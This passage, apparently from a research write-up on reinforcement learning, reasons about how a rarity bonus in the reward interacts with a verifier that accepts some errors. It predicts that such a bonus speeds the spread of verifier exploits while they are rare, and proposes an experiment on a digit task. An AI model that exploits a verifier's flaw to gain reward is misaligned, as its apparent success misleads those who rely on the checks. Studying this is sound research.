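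If the error that the verifier accepts is instead common and the correct solution is rare, the same reward favours the correct solution. A rarity bonus should therefore help exploits of a verifier flaw spread while few responses use them, and slow their spread once most responses do. One could test this conveniently on the digit task by training with and without the bonus, starting from several different shares of accepted errors.
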